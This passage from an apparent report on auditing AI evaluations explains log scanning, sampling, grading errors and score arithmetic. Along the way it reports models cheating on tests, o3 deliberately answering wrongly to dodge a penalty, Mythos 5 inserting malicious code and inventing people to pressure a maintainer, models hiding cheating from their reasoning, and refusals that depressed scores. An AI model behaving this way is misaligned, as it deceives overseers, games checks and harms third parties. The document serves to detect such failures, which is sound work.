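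Reviewing individual runs can greatly change a headline score. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Judge models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding the scores. OpenAI reported that this kind of review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

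Reading the logs of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs did not give METR (2026) a usable figure. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Counting cheats as failures, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. All three figures came from the same runs, so a reviewer checking such a figure also needs the evaluator's rule for treating cheats and the list of runs it affected.

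### Searching thousands of logs

Reading 6,390 logs is impractical when many are longer than 10,000 words, so evaluators use scanners, which are programs or judge models that look for a pattern in every log. Dubois and colleagues, from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, explain how to do this in seven steps and illustrate them with a test in which a model attempted each of the 40 Cybench tasks ten times.

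The first step is to define the purpose, which here was to check whether anything had invalidated the results. The second is to put the logs into a searchable database and deal with incomplete runs. The third is to read some of the logs, a step that Dubois and colleagues admit people are tempted to skip. By reading them, the researchers discovered that the scores were unexpectedly low because the model was declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.

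In the fourth step, the evaluators narrow a broad question to one they can check by looking for visible signs in the logs. "Can the results be trusted?" became "Did refusals cause the failures?" In the fifth step, they build the scanner. A first version searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in many other ways. The team replaced it with a judge model that sorted each log into one of four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge had to read whole logs, because a model may refuse at first and do the task later. Judge models sometimes start solving the task instead of grading it, or report things that aren't in the log, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the passage they rely on.

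The sixth step is to compare the scanner's results with human labels. The evaluators select logs from every group, including passes, failures and doubtful cases, and people label them, ideally without seeing the scanner's results. If a scanner only flags problems, people must also read logs it didn't flag, to find the cases it missed. Evaluators then calculate precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1. The seventh step is to use the labels, for example by rerunning the attempts in which the model refused.

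The refusal scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 on 400 labelled logs, but only one researcher labelled them, because the team considered refusals fairly easy to recognise. The comparison also led the team to widen its definition of refusal to include models that abandon a task as unsolvable. The team then compared the scanner with the validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on logs that were not used to refine the definition, whenever possible. Dubois and colleagues leave open how many logs a validation needs.

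Scanners do much worse on harder questions. When Kirgis and colleagues had judge models look for faulty τ-Bench tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 and was right about 23, a precision of 66%, with a recall of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with 73% precision and 96% recall. Human labels aren't perfect either. An Amazon team had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two groups of reviewers agreed on only 41. A good result for one scanner therefore gives little reason to trust another, and a developer that reports "we scanned for cheating and found none" should supply the scanner's instructions, the name of the judge model and the human labels.

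False alarms matter less than misses when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of the 500 invented logs contain it, and a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 15 logs, ten of them wrongly, and somebody can read them all in a day or two. If the scanner instead raises no false alarms but misses three of the five, nobody will know to read those three.

Cost is a weak reason not to scan logs. UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long logs for one behaviour. At that price, checking all 500 invented logs for one behaviour would cost less than £200, although newer agents may produce much longer logs. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that judge models reintroduce the problems of automatic grading. They accept that the method is imperfect, but point out that recognising one behaviour in a text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

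### When a sample is enough

A reviewer with little time may prefer to read a random sample. Whether that is enough depends on how common the behaviour is and what the developer has claimed.

Take a behaviour that occurs in 1% of the 500 logs, so in five of them, and a reviewer who reads 50 logs chosen at random. The sample misses all five if every one of them is among the 450 unread logs. The chance of that is

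(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) ≈ 0.59.

The reviewer will more likely than not find none of the five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read 225 logs. If a behaviour appears in 10% of the logs, a reviewer who reads 50 has only about a 0.4% chance of missing it.

If 50 random logs contain no cheating, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 28 of the 500 do. But 27 runs with cheating could still account for almost half of the 60 successes. A random sample is good for detecting common faults and estimating how often they happen, but to support a claim that something never happened, the reviewer needs to search every log.

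Choosing logs deliberately often works better than choosing them at random. Only about six of the 50 random logs would be successes, so a reviewer who suspects that cheating has inflated the score should read all 60 successes instead. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that hit a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A reviewer can't use logs chosen this way to estimate how common a fault is without correcting for the selection.

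Reviewers can also use the structure of the test to choose which logs to read. If one of the 100 hypothetical tasks is broken, the fault probably appears in all five of its logs. Those are 1% of the total, so a random sample of 50 logs will miss them 59% of the time. A reviewer who reads one log from each task will find the fault, provided that it leaves a visible trace. UK AISI found its refusing model with similarly little effort, from a chart of log lengths.

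The most serious behaviour can appear in just one log. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 that gave seven models access to the open internet over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A reviewer who read 12 of the 122 logs at random would have had a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten runs, but only a 10% chance of seeing the worst one.

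On 28 July, three days after the behaviour had started, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. Staff then reviewed every run with scanners and by hand. The logs were essential for working out what had happened, but nobody had read them until the team noticed the traffic. The institute now plans to monitor such tests while they run.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

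Sometimes only the reasoning trace in a log shows why a model did something. Kirgis and colleagues quote a trace in which OpenAI's o3 decided to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. The wrong answers alone would have looked like ignorance. A trace like that is strong evidence of a problem, but finding no such remark is much weaker evidence that there is none.

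Models often don't write about what they are doing. In UK AISI's July report, models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. When a log contains no reasoning, the model may have written none, the harness may have failed to save it, or the developer may have withheld it, and the log should record which.

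Signs that a model suspects it is being tested are also hard to interpret. Apollo Research found them in 52% of GPT-5.5's samples in a test for deliberate underperformance. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned being tested far less often. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may write about them less. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the first explanation harder to believe.

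With 52% of traces mentioning a test, a reviewer can compare the model's behavior in those traces with its behavior in the rest. If 98% mentioned one, a set of 500 logs would include only ten that didn't, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

Awareness of a test can also influence a model without appearing in the text. Anthropic has looked for it with tools that read a model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit logs. cheema also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how far to discount the audit. Because awareness can be missing from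 the text, a reviewer may not be able to check a claim about a model's motives from the text of a log alone, and the internal readings would have to be part of the evidence.

A model's written reasoning may be a bad explanation of its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who took the traces at face value would record an innocent misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

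Training can make traces even less informative. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to conceal its intentions. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-deployment tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

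A clean reasoning trace is stronger or weaker evidence depending partly on how the developer trained the model, which an evaluation log doesn't record. The reviewer has to ask the developer whether any reward or penalty in training was ever applied to the written reasoning, even by accident.

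## Grading code and the arithmetic behind the headline score

Even if a reviewer has all 500 logs from the invented cyber test and trusts them, the 12% score still depends on the rule the developer used to tell successes from failures, which attempts it counted, and how it averaged them. To regrade the test, the reviewer has to repeat each of these steps.

### What regrading needs

Regrading starts with the exact text of every task and its reference answer, because a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark on laboratory protocols. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used an open-ended version instead of the multiple-choice one, to make the test harder and more realistic. OpenAI disclosed the change, but nobody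 could regrade the open-ended answers with the original multiple-choice key.

If a program did the grading, the reviewer needs the version of its code that the developer ran. An easy first check is to run the grader on each task's reference solution, which should pass. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists reference solutions that fail their own test as a common cause of misleading agent scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that compares a program's output with a stored text character by character, and so fails a correct program that leaves out the final line break. The invented grader could similarly reject the right string if the model put a full stop after it.

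For a judge model, the reviewer needs the exact version, the full prompt and the rubric, the written guide to what earns a mark. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that judges favour long answers and follow instructions inside the answers they are grading. It also finds that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring automatic graders into agreement with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher when the rubric had two levels per criterion than when it had three.

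If people did the grading, the reviewer needs their instructions and each person's marks from before anyone averaged them or settled disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how far human graders agreed, and a reviewer can check that figure only with the individual marks. Raw agreement is easy to misread when successes are rare. In a test with a 12% success rate, a grader that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with a perfect grader 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be zero for this grader.

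The last items are the 500 individual scores and a list of every attempt the developer left out, with the reason for each decision and its date.

### How far judge models are from experts

A judge model can rank answers well and still give them the wrong absolute scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with three domain experts on chemical and biological tests. The experts agreed closely with one another, and the judge's ranking was broadly similar to theirs. But on a 100-point scale, the judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for how well models resisted misuse, and 18.4 points higher for how usable their harmful answers were. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. Whether a model crosses a danger threshold depends on its absolute score, and errors this large could easily put it on the wrong side.

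The error also depends on whose answers the judge is grading. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about German law, tested whether a judge could stand in for a human expert. The judge passed on answers written by people but failed on answers from language models. A developer that validated its judge only on human answers would know little about how well the judge grades a model's answers.

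A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance, although its sample contained only answers another judge had already flagged as harmful.

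A known error rate is much less of a problem than an unknown one, because a reviewer can correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity, the share of true failures that it fails:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

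If a judge had produced the invented 12%, the true rate could be higher or lower, depending on the judge's errors. If the judge never passed a failure but passed only 60% of true successes, the true rate would be 0.12 / 0.6, or 20%, which is the developer's threshold. If it passed every success but also 5% of failures, the true rate would be 0.07 / 0.95, or about 7.4%.

The two error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. A small set makes the corrected score very uncertain. If the 60% were based on only 20 true successes, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give the corrected 20% a standard error of about 4.4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 29%. The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the tested model's answers as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge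 Estimation* (2026) advises against using one calibration set for several models by default. It also recommends that reports state whether a score is raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was, and what kind of randomness the error bars cover. A reviewer should therefore ask for human grades on a sample of the tested model's answers.

### Broken tasks and rejected solutions

Program graders make mistakes too, and some tasks are impossible for any model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Agents in these runs operated websites and desktop software. Two judge models read every run, and two groups of people reviewed every run on which the judges disagreed, plus a sample of the rest.

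The audit found that 15.3% of the failures were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another 3.3% of the runs, the saved record was too poor to show what caused the failure.

If the invented grader had wrongly rejected 10.7% of its 440 failures, the model would have had 47 more successes and a score of 21.4%, above the threshold. The real error rate is probably much lower, because a hidden string is easier to check than a finished web task. Error rates in the audit varied widely between graders. WebArena's grader had rejected a good solution in 21.7% of the sampled failures, but the audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 sampled failures from WorkArena, whose grader checks specific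 database records. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how many successes were wrong.

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to audit far more tasks, 34,285 from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, at 42.2%, and about half of their problems were in the grading. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for safety benchmarks, about 31% of their tasks would have a major fault. This estimate is rough because the 56 cases came from 12 benchmarks that developers often use for capability claims.

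OpenAI has audited two benchmarks made from real software projects. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. OpenAI had selected tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the figure is easy to misquote as the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 were faulty.

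OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but has since retracted that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An audit using AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers counted 249.

A model can pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if only about 70% of the tasks were sound, that model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Removing broken tasks can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. In the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, it usually raised scores. Average performance increased by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line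 work, and the ranking of the models changed.

### One set of logs, several scores

Suppose the reviewer finds that 15 of the invented developer's 100 tasks are broken and that the model never solved any of them. That accounts for 75 failed attempts. The model also refused in another 100 attempts, on other tasks. Its 60 successes are spread over 40 tasks, 20 of which it solved once and 20 twice. The reviewer could now calculate any of these figures without changing a single log:

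| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt | 60 / 500 | 12% |
| Leave out attempts on broken tasks | 60 / 425 | 14.1% |
| Leave out refusals as well | 60 / 325 | 18.5% |
| Also pass five valid solutions that the grader had rejected | 65 / 325 | 20% |
| Count tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count tasks solved at least once, without the broken ones | 40 / 85 | 47% |

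There is a good case for leaving out the broken tasks, since they measure nothing about the model. Whether to leave out refusals depends on the claim. If the claim is that safeguards block misuse, a refusal is a result and should stay in. If the claim is about capability, leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on the attempts it refused as on the others. The score on sound tasks would be 14.1% if the model had failed all 100 refused attempts, and 37.6% (160 out of 425) if it had succeeded in all of them. A developer making a capability claim should therefore test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

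After the exclusions, just five wrongly rejected solutions would be enough to bring the model to the threshold, whereas the original 12% seemed to leave room for 40. A developer that chooses its exclusions after seeing the scores can often choose which side of the threshold the model falls on. The exclusion rules are therefore part of the raw evidence, and a reviewer should want proof that they predate the results.

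The 40% is pass@5, a different average of the same scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. By that advice, a developer worried about a persistent attacker should report the 40%, or at least report it next to the 12%.

Exclusions can also make the average over attempts differ from the average over tasks. Suppose that the 60 successes fell on only 12 tasks, five on each, and that excluding the 100 refusals left every sound task with at least one attempt. Averaging over attempts still gives 18.5%. Averaging within each task first, then across tasks, gives 12 out of 85, or 14.1%. An evaluator could report either figure as "the success rate after exclusions".

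More technical names can be just as ambiguous. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a shared format for evaluation results, give the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower figure is better. Researchers often use it to see how much a model suffers when they compress it. The calculation starts from the model's total loss on the text, L, and divides it by the length of the text. One widely used script counts the length in tokens, and another program counts it in words:

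perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

For Llama-2-7B, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second gives 8.79, even though the model, the text and the total loss are identical. The figures differ because the text contains about 1.28 tokens per word. Anyone who compared a 5.47 from one paper with an 8.79 from another might wrongly conclude that compression had badly damaged the model. A reviewer needs the formula or the code to rule out this mistake, because both formulas produce a metric with the same name.

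### How uncertain the 12% is

The standard error of the 12% is about 1.5 points only if all 500 attempts are independent. Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because a model that succeeds at it once is more likely to succeed at it again. The right error bar depends on what the developer wants to claim.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of evaluations. NIST's *New Report*, its summary of the work, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. Error in estimating benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between repeated attempts at the same question, while estimates of generalized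 accuracy are also subject to error from the choice of questions.

In the invented test, the reviewer can estimate the error for generalized accuracy by calculating a success rate for each task, taking the standard deviation of the 100 rates, and dividing by √100:

| | 60 successes on 12 tasks | 60 successes on 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, attempts treated as independent | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
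| Standard error for these 100 tasks | 0 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error for similar tasks in general | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval for similar tasks in general | 6% to 18% | 9% to 15% |

If the model always solves the same 12 of the 100 tasks, its score is a poor guide to other tasks, because a different set of 100 might have contained 7 or 17 that it could solve. A threshold for cyberattacks concerns real targets, so the developer should use the wider interval, which accounts for the choice of tasks.

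None of the intervals in the table reaches 20%, but the exclusions change that. If the refusals covered all five attempts at 20 tasks, the model would have solved 12 of the remaining 65. The score would still be 18.5%, but with a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval from 9% to 28%. The claim "below our 20% threshold" would then be true of the score, but the test would not establish whether the model could solve more than 20% of similar tasks.

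Error bars of this kind treat the tasks as a random sample from some larger set, but the invented tasks weren't drawn at random. The interval doesn't account for errors caused by leaving out a whole kind of attack, by broken tasks, or by a faulty grader.

NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a trial with 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It also helped find suspect questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers' labels may be wrong.

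The method can distinguish results whose averages look the same. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more. The 83% average doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone relying on one answer.

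### The case for item-level data

Nearly all of these checks need one score per task and attempt. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should publish such data with every average whenever law and ethics allow. Their term "item-level data" also covers the questions, the test conditions and the models' responses. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

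One analysis measures an item's discrimination, the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a good item, so a correlation near zero or below suggests an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. In MMLU, a widely used set of knowledge questions, one item had a correlation of 0.84, but on some others several strong models did worse than weaker ones.

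Another analysis found a problem with what a whole test measures. A set of puzzles called bAbI Task 15 is meant to measure simple deduction, with questions such as which animal a wolf named Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, the groups matched the answers. The answer was almost always "wolf" in one group and always "sheep" in another. The test apparently measured, in part, each model's tendency to name a particular animal, which an average score could not have revealed.

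Comparing runs item by item can also explain why they disagree. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 public tests on three models and compared each result with the official one. For one test, the official and repeated runs used different examples, although both had followed the same recipe.

These methods are limited for safety claims because discrimination and difficulty estimates need results from many models, and a developer's folder may cover only one. The invented developer could partly make up for this by running its older models on the same tasks, since a task that the older models solve and the new one fails is worth checking.

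The main objection to publishing test items is that the questions and answers may end up in training data, so later models may score well by remembering them. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders with item-level responses can investigate suspected leaks. They would also accept holding some items back, giving access only to verified users, or delaying publication. These compromises are more convincing than the filtering reply, which is weak for dangerous-capability tests because it relies on the developer to do the filtering and because some of the questions would be hazardous to publish at all.

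The objection also applies much less to scores than to questions. A table of 500 rows, with a task number, an attempt number, a score and a code for any exclusion, reveals no test content. A reviewer could use it to recompute the 12%, the 18.5%, the 40% and all the error bars. The table wouldn't show whether task 37 is broken. To check that, somebody outside the developer has to see the task itself, under whatever protection a secret test set needs.

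The other objection is the extra work involved. Jiang and colleagues point out that the responses already exist once a test is over, so what remains is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. For a table of 500 scores, this takes very little effort.

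## Sampling settings, serving conditions and test software

Regrading can confirm that the hypothetical developer counted correctly, but only a rerun can show whether the model would do about as well again. The rerun has to repeat the settings the developer chose, such as the temperature, and details it may never have noticed, such as the version of a software library.

| Part of the setup | How it could change the invented 12% |
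|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | They control how often the model departs from its most probable next token, and so how much its attempts at one task differ |
| Reasoning effort | With less reasoning, the model may attack before it has worked out where the flaw is |
| Token limit | A low limit ends attempts before the model reaches the hidden string |
| Number of attempts | Ten attempts per task instead of five would raise the share of tasks solved at least once |
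| System prompt | Different standing instructions may make the model refuse or give up early |
| Provider | One provider may accept shorter inputs than another, so the model loses track of long tasks |
| Inference engine | Another engine may have different defaults and do the arithmetic differently |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding can change which token comes out on top |
| Harness version and code commit | An update may change the prompt, the time limits or the grading |
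| Container images and tool versions | A rebuilt test machine may install a repaired server that no longer has the flaw |

Top-k limits sampling to the model's k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability. An inference engine is software that runs a model's weights to generate text. A commit identifies one exact state of a program's code, and a container image is a packaged copy of the software on a test machine.

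### Settings the tester chooses

The limit on output tokens can greatly affect a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only this limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut every answer short, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

A score of 0.08% is plainly suspect, but the 51.55% score at 256 tokens could pass for a mediocre model's real result, even though 59.2% of the outputs had hit the limit. When Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode and kept the 256-token limit, the score was 8.4%, because the model used all its tokens on reasoning before writing an answer. A reviewer therefore needs both the limit and the share of attempts that hit it. Verma recommends raising the limit until that share is close to zero. This works for school mathematics,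 but in long agent tasks extra tokens may keep improving the results, so the choice of limit becomes part of elicitation.

The raw evidence also needs to include the exact wording of the system prompt, because a reviewer who has only a paraphrase is running a different test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that agents often cope well with real technical failures, such as a tool that times out, but may fail when someone words the same request differently.

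### Serving conditions

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the inference engine affects a model's test results. They kept the weights, prompts, number format and hardware the same, and set the temperature to zero, so that the model's most probable token was always chosen. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference engine and 61.9% with another, Ollama. Its answers differed between the two engines on 27% of the questions. The choice of engine also shifted the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, by 8.9 percentage points, so this choice can affect claims about safeguards too.

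Rerunning the test on one engine would not have revealed the problem. Both GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of zero across twelve random seeds, so anyone who repeated the Ollama run would have got 61.9% every time and might have thought the result reliable. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to the engines' default settings, which users can correct, and partly to small numerical differences caused by techniques that speed up the engines. The models ranked in the same order as on the reference engine in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The problem is therefore unlikely to change a comparison between models, but it could change whether a model's score crosses a danger threshold.

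An evaluator using a commercial provider may not know which engine runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. It advises evaluators to do a small trial run, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This is sensible for evaluators who want to test something new, but it is circular for a reviewer checking the published score, because adjusting the setup until it reproduces that score does not confirm it.

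### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A model often produces different texts from the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always takes its most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when it answered one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

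The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it first added 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then added 100, it would round 100.8 to 101. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token.

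According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order does vary when a language model generates text, but not for the commonly given reason that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish unpredictably. Its researchers repeated one typical calculation 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

The order changes because of batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and its software chooses the fastest way to divide up the work for a batch of that size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. For a single request, two processors share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each processor computes whole sums as ((a + b) + c) + d. The user's result therefore depends on how busy the server was.

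The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once one word changes, everything after it can change too. Reasoning models write long texts with many near-ties, and an agent that types a different command also gets a different reply from the test machine.

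Yuan and colleagues ran the same tests in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so this amounts to fewer than three of them. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 on MATH500. Changing the number format can also change the text a model produces. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on one GPU. It found that each format gave repeatable outputs when the GPU handled one request at a time, but the two formats' outputs diverged from each other.

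### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, which also lets users set a random seed for each request so that outputs repeat at temperatures above zero.

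The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed an exactly repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with such methods. They instead processed each prompt alone and then padded every batch to the same size, which raised output by 15% to 324% over the methods that fix the order of addition. *EigenAI* (2026), however, reports only about 1.8% more delay on a tightly fixed set of software, so much of the slowdown may depend on engineering.

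These modes guarantee less than their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked in *Vosti* whether the numbers behind each token choice matched bit for bit. The special mode of vLLM, a widely used engine, passed every test on one Llama model. On a Gemma model, one version of the mode matched in only 193 of 296 tests that varied the batch. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and has a formal proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes. Even a perfect guarantee applies to only one configuration. Zhao and colleagues make no promise for different hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of splitting a model across GPUs.

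A developer could easily accept running 500 test attempts a third more slowly. Exact repetition would help a reviewer confirm that the logs came from the stated setup, and it would make faults easier to track down. But it would not show whether the 60 successes in the invented test were typical or due to luck, because an exact replay would give the same 60 either way. Exact repetition is also hard to achieve with agents. If a test machine prints the time of day, the model receives a different input on the second run, and its output may change even if the engine is deterministic.

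### How close a rerun should come

Verma distinguishes three standards for a repeated run: identical text, the same outcome on each task, and the same overall statistics. The invented claim is about a success rate, so only the overall statistics have to agree. If identical text were required, an honest developer could fail just because its server was busier on the second day.

Suppose the rerun gives 75 successes in 500 attempts, or 15%, against the original 60. A simple binomial test treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success. The two runs together have a success rate of 13.5%, and the gap between them, measured in standard errors, is

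z = (0.15 − 0.12) / √(0.135 × 0.865 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.4.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so by this test the rerun is unremarkable.

The test is too lenient, though, because both runs use the same 100 tasks and some tasks are much harder than others. A task that the model always solves, or never solves, adds no randomness to the score. If p is the average chance of success and V is the variance of that chance between tasks, then

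variance of the score = (p(1 − p) − V) / 500.

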